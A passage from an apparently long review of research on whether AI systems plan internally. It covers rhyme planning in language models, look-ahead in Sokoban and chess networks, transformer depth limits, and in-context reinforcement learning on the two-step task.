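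Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested that last possibility on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained three copies of the model with GRPO on 20,000 transitions from ALFWorld. Each copy read the task, the history and an action, then reasoned about them and predicted the next observation. The first copy was rewarded when its prediction was close enough in meaning to the true next observation. The second was rewarded for closeness to a real observation from another transition, so its target was usually wrong. The third was rewarded by coin flip. The training was otherwise the same.

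Each copy then played the game, attempting every task 64 times. In one version, the prompt listed the actions available at each step, and in another the model had to write them itself. A separate language model judged the copies' predictions for 1,200 new transitions. All figures are percentages.

| Training signal | Correct predictions | Single-try success, with list | Solved within 64 tries, with list | Single-try success, no list | Solved within 64 tries, no list |
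|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| True next observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

With the list, training on true observations raised single-try success by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched observations raised it by 23.1 points, even though it made the model's predictions much worse. Training on coin flips, which carry no information about the game, raised it by 18.9 points. Correct content therefore seems to have added about three to seven points. Without the list, the copy trained on true observations did worst of the three. The game could not execute its command at 65 percent of steps, compared with 50 percent for the copy trained on mismatched observations.

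The pattern recurred in other experiments. With the list, true observations again beat mismatched ones by less than three points when a different training method replaced GRPO. In ScienceWorld, the other text environment, the copy trained on true observations predicted best (72 percent, against 10 for mismatched targets and 34 for coin flips) but solved the fewest tasks of the three within 64 tries. On VisualWebArena, a set of website tasks, coin-flip training alone raised the share of tasks solved within 64 tries from 34.8 to 39.8 percent.

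Che and colleagues traced the gains to changes in the models' behavior. The untrained model spent a quarter of its steps in repetitive loops, compared with 2 or 3 percent for the copies trained with GRPO. The trained copies also produced far fewer commands that the game could not execute, and they more often compared actions in their reasoning. It is unclear why a random reward should have these effects, though Che and colleagues cite earlier findings that nearly uninformative rewards can improve scores on reasoning tests.

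The reward did matter in one respect, because the copies did worse at the game when the researchers shuffled the scores among a group of predictions. With mismatched targets, shuffling lowered single-try success from 34.6 to 31.7 percent but raised prediction accuracy from 27.3 to 49.6 percent. Giving each prediction its own score therefore helped the copies play, even though it was teaching them false predictions.

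The audit's closest test of whether the copies use their predictions is a comparison at 710 fixed points in the game. Che and colleagues measured the odds each copy gave to the true next observation over a false one. These odds were about 10,000 times higher for the copy trained on true observations than for the copy trained on mismatched ones. If the two copies chose actions by these predictions, they should often have chosen differently. But after reasoning, they and the coin-flip copy made similar choices, which differed from the untrained model's. In one episode, a copy with mismatched training wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then did it anyway and went on to complete the task, so its action can't have depended on that prediction.

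This is good evidence that success after prediction training doesn't show that an agent consults its predictions, but weaker evidence that the agents consult no predictions at all. The researchers measured predictions with the same kind of prompt they had used in training, which told the model to act as a world model. Mismatched training may have taught the model to give strange answers to that prompt without damaging whatever knowledge it uses when it plays. Even with the list, the untrained model failed to produce a usable command at 63 percent of steps, so it could improve a lot by learning to issue valid commands, and foresight had little room to make a difference. The confidence intervals cover variation between tasks and decision points but not between training runs, which makes the 2.7-point gap between true and mismatched targets hard to interpret.

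The two studies are therefore compatible. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* is larger, was already competent with tools, and works on tasks where a mistake about a mail server can waste a whole session, so it may well use its predictions more than Qwen2.5-7B does in a household game. But the study had no mismatched or coin-flip control, so nobody knows how much of the model's gains depended on learning what really happens. The same is true of the gains from ECHO, a method by Shrivastava and colleagues that trains agents to predict terminal output while they learn to act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that ECHO roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

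Che and colleagues' controls would show whether the larger model's gains depend on correct content. To show that the model acts on its predictions, an experimenter would also have to leave the weights alone and change a single prediction, for instance by editing the model's reasoning to state that the mail server chooses a route before checking the recipient. If the model then went back to the routing settings, that would show that its choice depended on the prediction.

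## Planning inside the forward pass

Editing a model's written reasoning can test only the predictions the model has written down. A network might also prepare for a later word, or compare possible actions, without writing anything down. To find out, experimenters read and change the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each position in the text. In language models they have mostly studied rhyme, because the first line of a couplet determines the sound of a word the model won't write until the end of the second.

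### Early commitment and comparison

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two conditions. In forward planning, the network has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes that word or concept to appear. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the network to write a context that suits it. "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably fails the second condition. A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation is unlikely to have helped produce "is".

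*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms, forward and backward planning, more loosely. Forward planning means creating an early representation that encodes properties of a later word, and backward planning means using that representation to generate the words in between. The paper calls planning "successful" only if the representation helps to cause the later word and the words in between make that later word more likely. Successful planning in this sense is close to what Hanna and Ameisen call latent planning.

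Neither definition requires the network to compare options. Suppose two networks must continue a poem whose first line mentions a carrot and ends in "grab it". One settles on "rabbit", because the carrot and the rhyme both suggest it, and picks words that lead there. The other predicts what sort of line "rabbit" and "habit" would each give, and picks the ending with the better line. Both networks satisfy both definitions, but only the second is a planner, because it chooses between options by their predicted outcomes. The first commits early to an ending and fits the other words to it, but its choice of ending could itself be a habit.

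### Probing, steering and patching

To train a probe for rhyme, experimenters record a network's activations at the line break of many couplets and fit the probe to predict the rhyming word that the network went on to write. As with the probes of board positions, success doesn't show that the network uses the information. The network may not even have a plan, as Hanna and Ameisen illustrate with a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, though the model only has to add two each time.

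Steering and patching test whether the network uses the information. In steering, experimenters add a vector to an activation x while the network runs:

x ← x + m × (average for rhyme B − average for rhyme A)

Each average is taken over activations at the same position in many lines with the same rhyme, and m sets the size of the change to the activation. If the network then produces rhyme B, some later computation must depend on that activation.

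Activation patching uses two runs instead. An experimenter might give the network one line that ends in "fright" and another that ends in "fear", then copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the first run now produces a rhyme for "fear", the copied activation carried information the network used. Patching usually keeps the network closer to its normal states than a strong push does. But both methods can redirect a network that has only selected a word in advance, so neither is enough to show that the network compared alternatives.

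### A couplet about a rabbit

The best-known evidence of latent planning in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To examine how the model produced this continuation, they trained a transcoder, another network that imitates part of the model using many units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, often respond to a single recognizable concept.

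Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", taken from another poem, the predicted final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

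The planned word also influenced the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which activated features for comparisons. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore met both conditions for latent planning in this poem.

It is less clear that the model compared the two words. Both were active at once, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several possibilities in advance. But the rhyme alone could have activated both, and the experiments don't show that the model predicted the line each word would lead to. The model may also not have checked the chosen word afterwards. Following a first line that ended in "light", the model with "green" injected wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads smoothly to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light". This is weak evidence, since a strong injection could overwhelm a check that normally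 works.

The result may not be typical of the model, either. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for simpler cases in five open-weight Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model needs some information about the noun to choose the right article. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, and the models in between improved with size.

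Features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", were active before the model wrote the article. Hanna and Ameisen lowered the probability of "an" by switching these features off in cases the model had got right, and raised it by multiplying the features by five in cases it had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tended to produce anyway. The noun features might have raised the score of "an" directly, so they repeated the test with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, which suggests that the noun features work partly through other features that select the article.

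A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, and so not need to plan. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". Treating the noun phrase as one word can't explain the choice of verb here. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

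The larger models succeed by latent planning over a very short distance. This planning doesn't involve comparing options, because the prompt already determines the noun and the article only has to agree with it.

### Couplets in open models

The same Qwen-3 models planned much less when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. Its features suggest that it mostly looked up the rhyme near the end of the second line. At that point, features for the end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model found the sound it had to match.

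Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, so they met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the altered lines did not lead into it noticeably better than the originals.

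Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme at the last word of the first line, and most models then produced that rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

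To measure preparation, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had each model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". The models could no longer look up the rhyme in the first line, but every model still produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models.

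The two studies seem to conflict because they measured preparation differently. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model completed each line, so it could find the rhyme at the last moment whatever the earlier words were. Maar and colleagues removed the steering at that stage, so their test can detect even a slight bias towards the rhyme. Their results would also fit a model that prepares only a few words ahead, since "enduring every" already makes "trick" likely. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found features in their larger models that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

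A similar difference appears with "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a different noun shifted the proportions of the two articles in all 23 models, but a model can show such a shift and still usually choose the wrong article.

### Moving the rhyme to the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested where models store the rhyme, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the final word much better from activations at the line break than from those at the words that followed. On general text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency, so the line break held information specific to the couplet.

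Patching gave a different result. For each model, Ma and Rui took five pairs of first lines with different rhymes, copied the activations at one position from one line's run to the other's, and sampled 100 completions. The table shows how often the completions used the rhyme of the line the activations came from when they replaced the activations at every layer.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
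|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the last word had a strong effect in the early layers, but most of that effect disappeared around layer 30. The effect of patching the line break rose at the same point and reached 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads, components that copy information between positions, carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The other models continued to use the last word, even though a probe could find the rhyme at the line break in the largest of them.

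This is a clear example of a network holding information without using it, but it doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B plans and the others don't. The heads may only have copied the sound of "fright" to a new place, without selecting a rhyming word. Ma and Rui measured how the line ended, not whether its earlier words prepared for the ending, so their experiment tests only the first condition. A model that reads the rhyme from the last word could also prepare for it. The 63 percent figure for Gemma-3-27B is also uncertain, because with only five pairs of lines its 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 78 percent.

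Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which is from a family that Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2 9B uses it and Llama-3 70B doesn't.

Experiments on smaller models have given negative results. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. On programming problems, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the "green" experiment on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a word at the line break, the model nearly always wrote it as the first word of the new line, and the rhyme at the end of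 the line did not change.

Jacopin had picked features by the words they promote, so he could have missed a plan stored in another form. To check, he also replaced the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, with the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not as a refutation of it.

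The rhyme studies are good evidence that models use the end of the first line when they choose the last word of the second, and that at least some models choose a few earlier words to fit that ending. Evidence that a model picks a specific word before it begins the line is strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the studies shows a model choosing between possible endings by predicting the line each would produce. The models studied are also small or old by late 2026 standards, so the results provide little evidence about leading models.

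Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may do little to encourage planning, because a model that wrongly favors "a" in training still gets the correct "an" as its next input. A model that learns from its own outputs must continue from its mistakes, which could encourage planning.

### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

The clearest case of learned planning comes from a network that learned from its own actions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied this network, which was trained by a model-free method on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes.

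The network is recurrent and convolutional, not a transformer. It keeps a memory between moves, laid out like the board with a set of numbers for each square, and it updates each square's numbers from those of nearby squares. It runs through its three layers three times before every move, and Bush and colleagues call each pass a tick.

Bush and colleagues say a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They first trained probes on the agent's activations for a single square to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter that square, or the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to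 targets.

The agent built its routes over successive ticks. It extended several at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, which resembles parallel bidirectional search. In some cases it first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others it reassigned boxes to different targets. It also revised its routes when the researchers made walls appear or disappear, a change to the transitions like the closed road in the opening section.

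Extra computation improved the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks of computation, the decoded routes predicted its later moves more accurately. Earlier work had shown that such agents solve more puzzles when given time to wait. This benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the representations of future moves.

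To test whether the plans controlled behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The percentages below show how often the agent then took the long route to solve the level, for each layer they changed.

| Route changed | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
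|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90 to 99% | 28 to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56 to 81% | 4 to 32% |

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is the weakest, because it rests mainly on examples of the agent abandoning bad routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) add a mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, where they partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network of the same general kind. They found weights that encode how each action changes a position. These weights form part of a learned transition model, which the network uses to extend its routes. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

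The Sokoban network meets the definition of a planner. It represents several courses of action, predicts where they lead, drops those that fail, and acts on the one that remains. Its training was model-free, so it shows that such training can produce a planner, as the sign example suggested.

These experiments don't show whether the network's control is fully model-based, because they never changed the value of an outcome. The network can plan for new target positions because they are part of its input. But putting a box on a target earned a reward throughout training, and if that reward stopped, the network would probably still plan well for putting boxes on targets.

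Sokoban also suits this kind of network unusually well, because each square's future depends on its neighbors and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a network without recurrence, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally combines a transformer with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer alone, choosing its move in a single pass through 15 layers. Its training data came from searches run by an earlier version of Leela, so, like the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates, it learned from a planner's results.

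Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two moves later (counting each player's turn as one move).

The researchers changed a small detail of each position that affected the best move. Then, one square at a time, they patched activations from the changed position into the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, the largest effect from any other square was equivalent, on average, to a cut to 37 percent. A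 probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, removing that single connection cut the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 percent. Other heads followed the ways that particular pieces move. When the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the third move, the network's preferred move became much less likely in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. The network therefore seems to use some of the consequences of a future move when choosing the present one.

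This is stronger evidence of model-based choice than an early representation of a rhyme, but Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disrupting the squares important to one line often made the network switch to the other, as we would expect if it compares them. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead and the results varied greatly with the type of position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also report that the network reasons about moves in parallel. The network could still be running several learned tactics side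 by side, with the strongest determining the move, so the case for a general search is weaker than in Sokoban.

The network can also look ahead correctly and then choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer directly to the stage that selects moves. In 8,648 of the puzzles they examined, an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working.

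Most of the missed solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network often played a quiet move instead. In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favored safe play, and steering against this tendency recovered 71.7 percent of the missed solutions.

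This looks like a habit overriding a plan within one forward pass. Safe moves are usually good, so training would strengthen a general preference for them. That preference can outweigh a winning line the network has already found. Experimenters who find planning inside a network therefore still need to check whether it determines the output.

### What a fixed number of layers permits

The Sokoban agent can improve its plan by waiting, but a transformer applies the same number of layers to every token. According to Maar and colleagues, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning by itself.

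Complexity theory partly supports this. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve, in a single pass, only problems in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve however long the input. If common conjectures are right, TC0 excludes the general problem of deciding whether a route connects two points in a graph, which is a basic part of planning.

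But the word "general" matters, because the limit applies to inputs of unbounded length. A network doesn't have to follow a route one step per layer. If it has worked out which points are two steps apart, it can combine pairs of these routes to find points four steps apart, then eight, and so on. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can solve the problem for inputs up to length

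n = 2^((d − 20)/2)

This gives 1,024 with 40 layers and more than a billion with 80. A fixed number of layers therefore allows a good deal of planning in principle, although the theorem concerns what some setting of the weights could compute and doesn't show that training would find that setting.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured what networks do learn from training. They used the star-shaped graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had failed, but asked for only the first node of the path. They trained each network on problems of a single depth and gave no credit for partial solutions.

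| Network | Deepest problems on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on problems of that depth | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given only examples in the prompt | 7 steps |
| Best models after training on 5-step problems | 8 steps |

All of these networks had to answer without written reasoning. The test for depth was lenient, because a network counted as successful if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. The results are still better evidence than the rhyme studies that a language model can choose by outcomes internally, because the graph is new each time and the right first step depends entirely on where it leads. In the small transformer, attention mostly ran backwards along the path from the goal, so the model may have found the right branch without evaluating the others.

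The small transformer's success also qualifies Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding of complete failure. The results may differ because networks that output only the first node can't learn the copying shortcut.

The main limit seems to be discovering the method. Large models trained only on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems solved some eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead, because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones and they could extend a method for short paths to longer ones. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path backwards from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

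## Learning a new task from the prompt: stored values, planning or neither

The graphs in Xu and colleagues' experiments were new in every prompt, but the task stayed the same, so training could build a method for it into the weights. A language model can also improve at a task while doing it, without any change to its weights. If the prompt lists the actions the model has tried and the rewards that followed, the model may begin to favor the actions that led to higher rewards, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. The model might keep something like stored values in its activations, plan with a model of the task that it has picked up from the prompt, or use a method that fits neither description.

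### Two learning rules in one network

Suppose a prompt records that lever L gave a reward of 1 and lever R gave 0.6. The network attends to those lines when it computes its next choice, so changing the recorded rewards changes its activations and can change the choice.

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) separates two loops of learning. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights over many tasks. The inner loop is whatever the trained network does with the experience in its prompt. As in the sign example, training can favor any inner procedure that produces good outputs, even one unlike the training algorithm.

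Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, give an example small enough to follow in full. Their network is a single attention layer of a simplified, linear kind. Its inner rule is SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action actually taken instead of the best one available. For n recorded steps, the rule is

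w ← w + (α/n) Σ [r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ] φ

Here φ is a list of numbers describing a state and the action taken there, φ′ describes the next state and action, and w holds the coefficients that turn such a description into a value. The prompt has one column for each step, containing φ, γφ′ and r, and a final column containing w. Attention scores each step's column by comparing it with the final column. Liang and Lai found network weights that make this score equal the prediction error in brackets. The layer then multiplies each φ by its score, averages the results, multiplies the average by α and adds it to w, so one pass through the layer performs one update.

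In the two-lever task, φ can be (1, 0) for L and (0, 1) for R, so w lists the two stored values. If w is (0.5, 0.6) and the prompt records one press of L that earned 1 and ended the trial, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With α at 0.1, the layer outputs (0.55, 0.6).

The layer was trained by supervised learning, not by SARSA. The training algorithm calculated the SARSA update separately, then used gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between this update and the layer's output. Liang and Lai proved that this training finds the right weights if it starts close enough to them, and their trained layers followed SARSA closely on new tasks. The layer only computed the update, while an ordinary program stored w and used it to choose actions.

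Another training method gives a network a record of actions and rewards from an environment and trains it to predict the best action there. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) uses this method and treats the network's output for an empty record as its prior. A network that minimized the training loss exactly would output the probability that each action is the best one, given the record, so this is a case of the Bayesian inference described earlier.

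### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues devised the two-step task in 2011 to test whether a learner uses stored values or a model. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) turned it into text. On each trial, the player boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Each planet has two aliens, and the player trades with one of them for either treasure or junk. The ships' probabilities stay fixed, but each alien's chance of giving treasure starts between 0.25 and 0.75 and drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

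Suppose a player values all four aliens at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.2. The player boards the ship to X, lands on Y, trades with an alien there and gets treasure, a reward of 1. A model-free learner that credits the reward to its first choice raises the value of the ship to X from 0.5 to 0.6. The ship to Y stays at 0.5, so the learner boards the ship to X again.

A model-based learner raises the value of the alien instead. Planet Y is now worth 0.6, because the player can go back to that alien, and planet X is still worth 0.5. The ship that usually goes to X is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the ship that usually goes to Y is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. This learner switches to the second ship because it is more likely to reach the planet where the player found treasure.

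| Last trial | Model-free learner's next choice | Model-based learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Other planet, treasure | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Usual planet, junk | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Other planet, junk | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

Only trials with a rare transition separate the two. Researchers can average a player's choices after each kind of trial, or they can fit competing models to the choices and compare how well they fit, as *Active inference and the two-step task* explains. People usually show a mixture of both patterns.

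### Language models as players

Binz and Schulz ran GPT-3 through 200 games of 20 trials each. After a rare transition, it became less likely to repeat its first choice if it had found treasure and more likely to if it had found junk. This matches the model-based pattern, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on deliberate, model-based learning. They were surprised, because the same model had given the quick, wrong answer to all three questions on a test of reflective thinking. For instance, it answered that if five machines need five minutes to make five widgets, 100 machines would need 100 minutes to make 100.

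*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave the same task to 35 models. It measures "model-basedness" as how much more a reward encourages repeating a choice after a common transition than after a rare one. GPT-4 scored well above the average person, and the other commercial models that could do the task scored at least as high as people. Models with more parameters scored higher, but the amount of training text and the inclusion of code made no clear difference. In five models, telling them to reason step by step raised the score by 65 percent, and telling them to start by working out the general principles raised it by 119 percent. The models tested, which include Claude 2 and Llama 2, are several generations old by late 2026.

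Model-free and model-based players collect the same treasure on average in the two-step task, according to Coda-Forno and colleagues, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* also notes that the original task gives people little incentive to be model-based. In a more recent argument about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) lists what an agent needs to perform this task: gradual learning from reward, an evaluation of first choices that uses the transition structure, and a memory that connects the first choice to its outcome. The second requirement is too strong if performing the task only means finding treasure, since model-free players find as much without it. Centaur could also reproduce the human mixture of model-free and model-based patterns by imitating the choices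 it was trained on.

### Objections to the two-step evidence

In the standard human task, a player has to learn or remember where each option usually leads. Coda-Forno and colleagues' prompt, which follows Binz and Schulz's method, includes this information in the options' names, "spaceship to planet X" and "spaceship to planet Y". A model could choose the planet whose name last appeared next to "treasures" and avoid the one whose name last appeared next to "junk". This rule produces the model-based choice in all four rows of the table without using the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 or representing what a ship does.

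Binz and Schulz's other results make such a shortcut plausible. In a task about substances in wine casks, GPT-3 made the same predictions whichever of two causal structures the prompt described, though the correct answers differed. The two-step results therefore don't show that GPT-3 learned a model of its environment from experience. An experimenter could test whether it does by giving the ships neutral names, so that only the record of past trips shows where each one goes, and then swapping their usual destinations partway through.

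The task is also in the training text. Binz and Schulz had this worry about the famous puzzles they gave GPT-3, which is partly why they turned to computer-generated experiments. Generating each game afresh prevents a model from memorizing the sequence of trials, but researchers have described the task's design in many papers since 2011. Later models may also have been trained on Binz and Schulz's paper, which explains which choices count as deliberate. Small changes in wording can matter too. GPT-3 solved a well-known card puzzle but failed it when the cards appeared in a different order, and Binz and Schulz concede that their generated tasks may be just as sensitive.

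A third group of objections comes from research on people. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* began as a study of habits, but participants' choices fitted neither model-free nor model-based learning. Suspecting that people had misunderstood the task, the researchers replaced the abstract instructions with a story about physical causes and effects, and all evidence of model-free learning disappeared. Simulations then showed that a planner with the wrong model of the task can look like a mixture of the two kinds of learner.

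For example, a player might take every rare transition as a sign that the ships have swapped routes. If the ship that usually goes to X lands on Y and the player finds treasure there, the player boards the same ship again, expecting it to return to Y. If the trade brings junk, the player changes ships to avoid Y. A model-free learner would make the same choices after a rare transition, but this player is planning throughout. A language model with a low score might similarly have misread the prompt.

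*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines another explanation, that people treat a series of actions as one unit. Someone who presses left and then right and wins may repeat the whole sequence, whatever screen appears in between. Their first choice then looks model-free, even if they picked the sequence by thinking about its outcome. Language models might also repeat a choice without assigning it any value. In a slot-machine task, GPT-3 favored the machine that had appeared more often in the prompt. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to next-token training, since a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

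Researchers who alter the task to avoid these problems have to work out the predictions again. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* points out that changing the task's structure changes which choices each strategy predicts.

### Prediction errors in Llama

Because many explanations fit the behavior, some researchers have looked for the learning rule in the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers, or blocks. In its simplified two-step game, choosing left always led to a state called Apple and choosing right always led to one called Orange, and a second choice there earned the reward. A random player made the choices for the first seven of 30 rounds, and Llama made the rest. Over 100 games, Llama did better than chance and often found the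 best sequence, but a version with 8 billion parameters did not.

Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to Llama's choices and scored how poorly each one fit, so lower scores are better. Q-learning scored 2,729, compared with 2,864 for a learner that used only immediate rewards and 5,745 for one that repeated frequent actions. The first choice never earned an immediate reward, so the gap between the first two scores suggests that Llama's choices depended on later rewards.

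They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations in terms of features, much like the transcoder used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error of the fitted Q-learner. The feature's activation jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the transitions partway through a game. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama did significantly worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the block's least error-correlated feature did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Setting the error feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the correlations with values and prediction errors in later blocks.

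In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of separate Q-learning agents on a 5-by-5 grid. It predicted the same moves worse when the researchers replaced the rewards in the prompt with random ones, so it had not learned only the sequence of moves. Removing features that tracked the agents' prediction errors again impaired its predictions, while removing control features had little effect.

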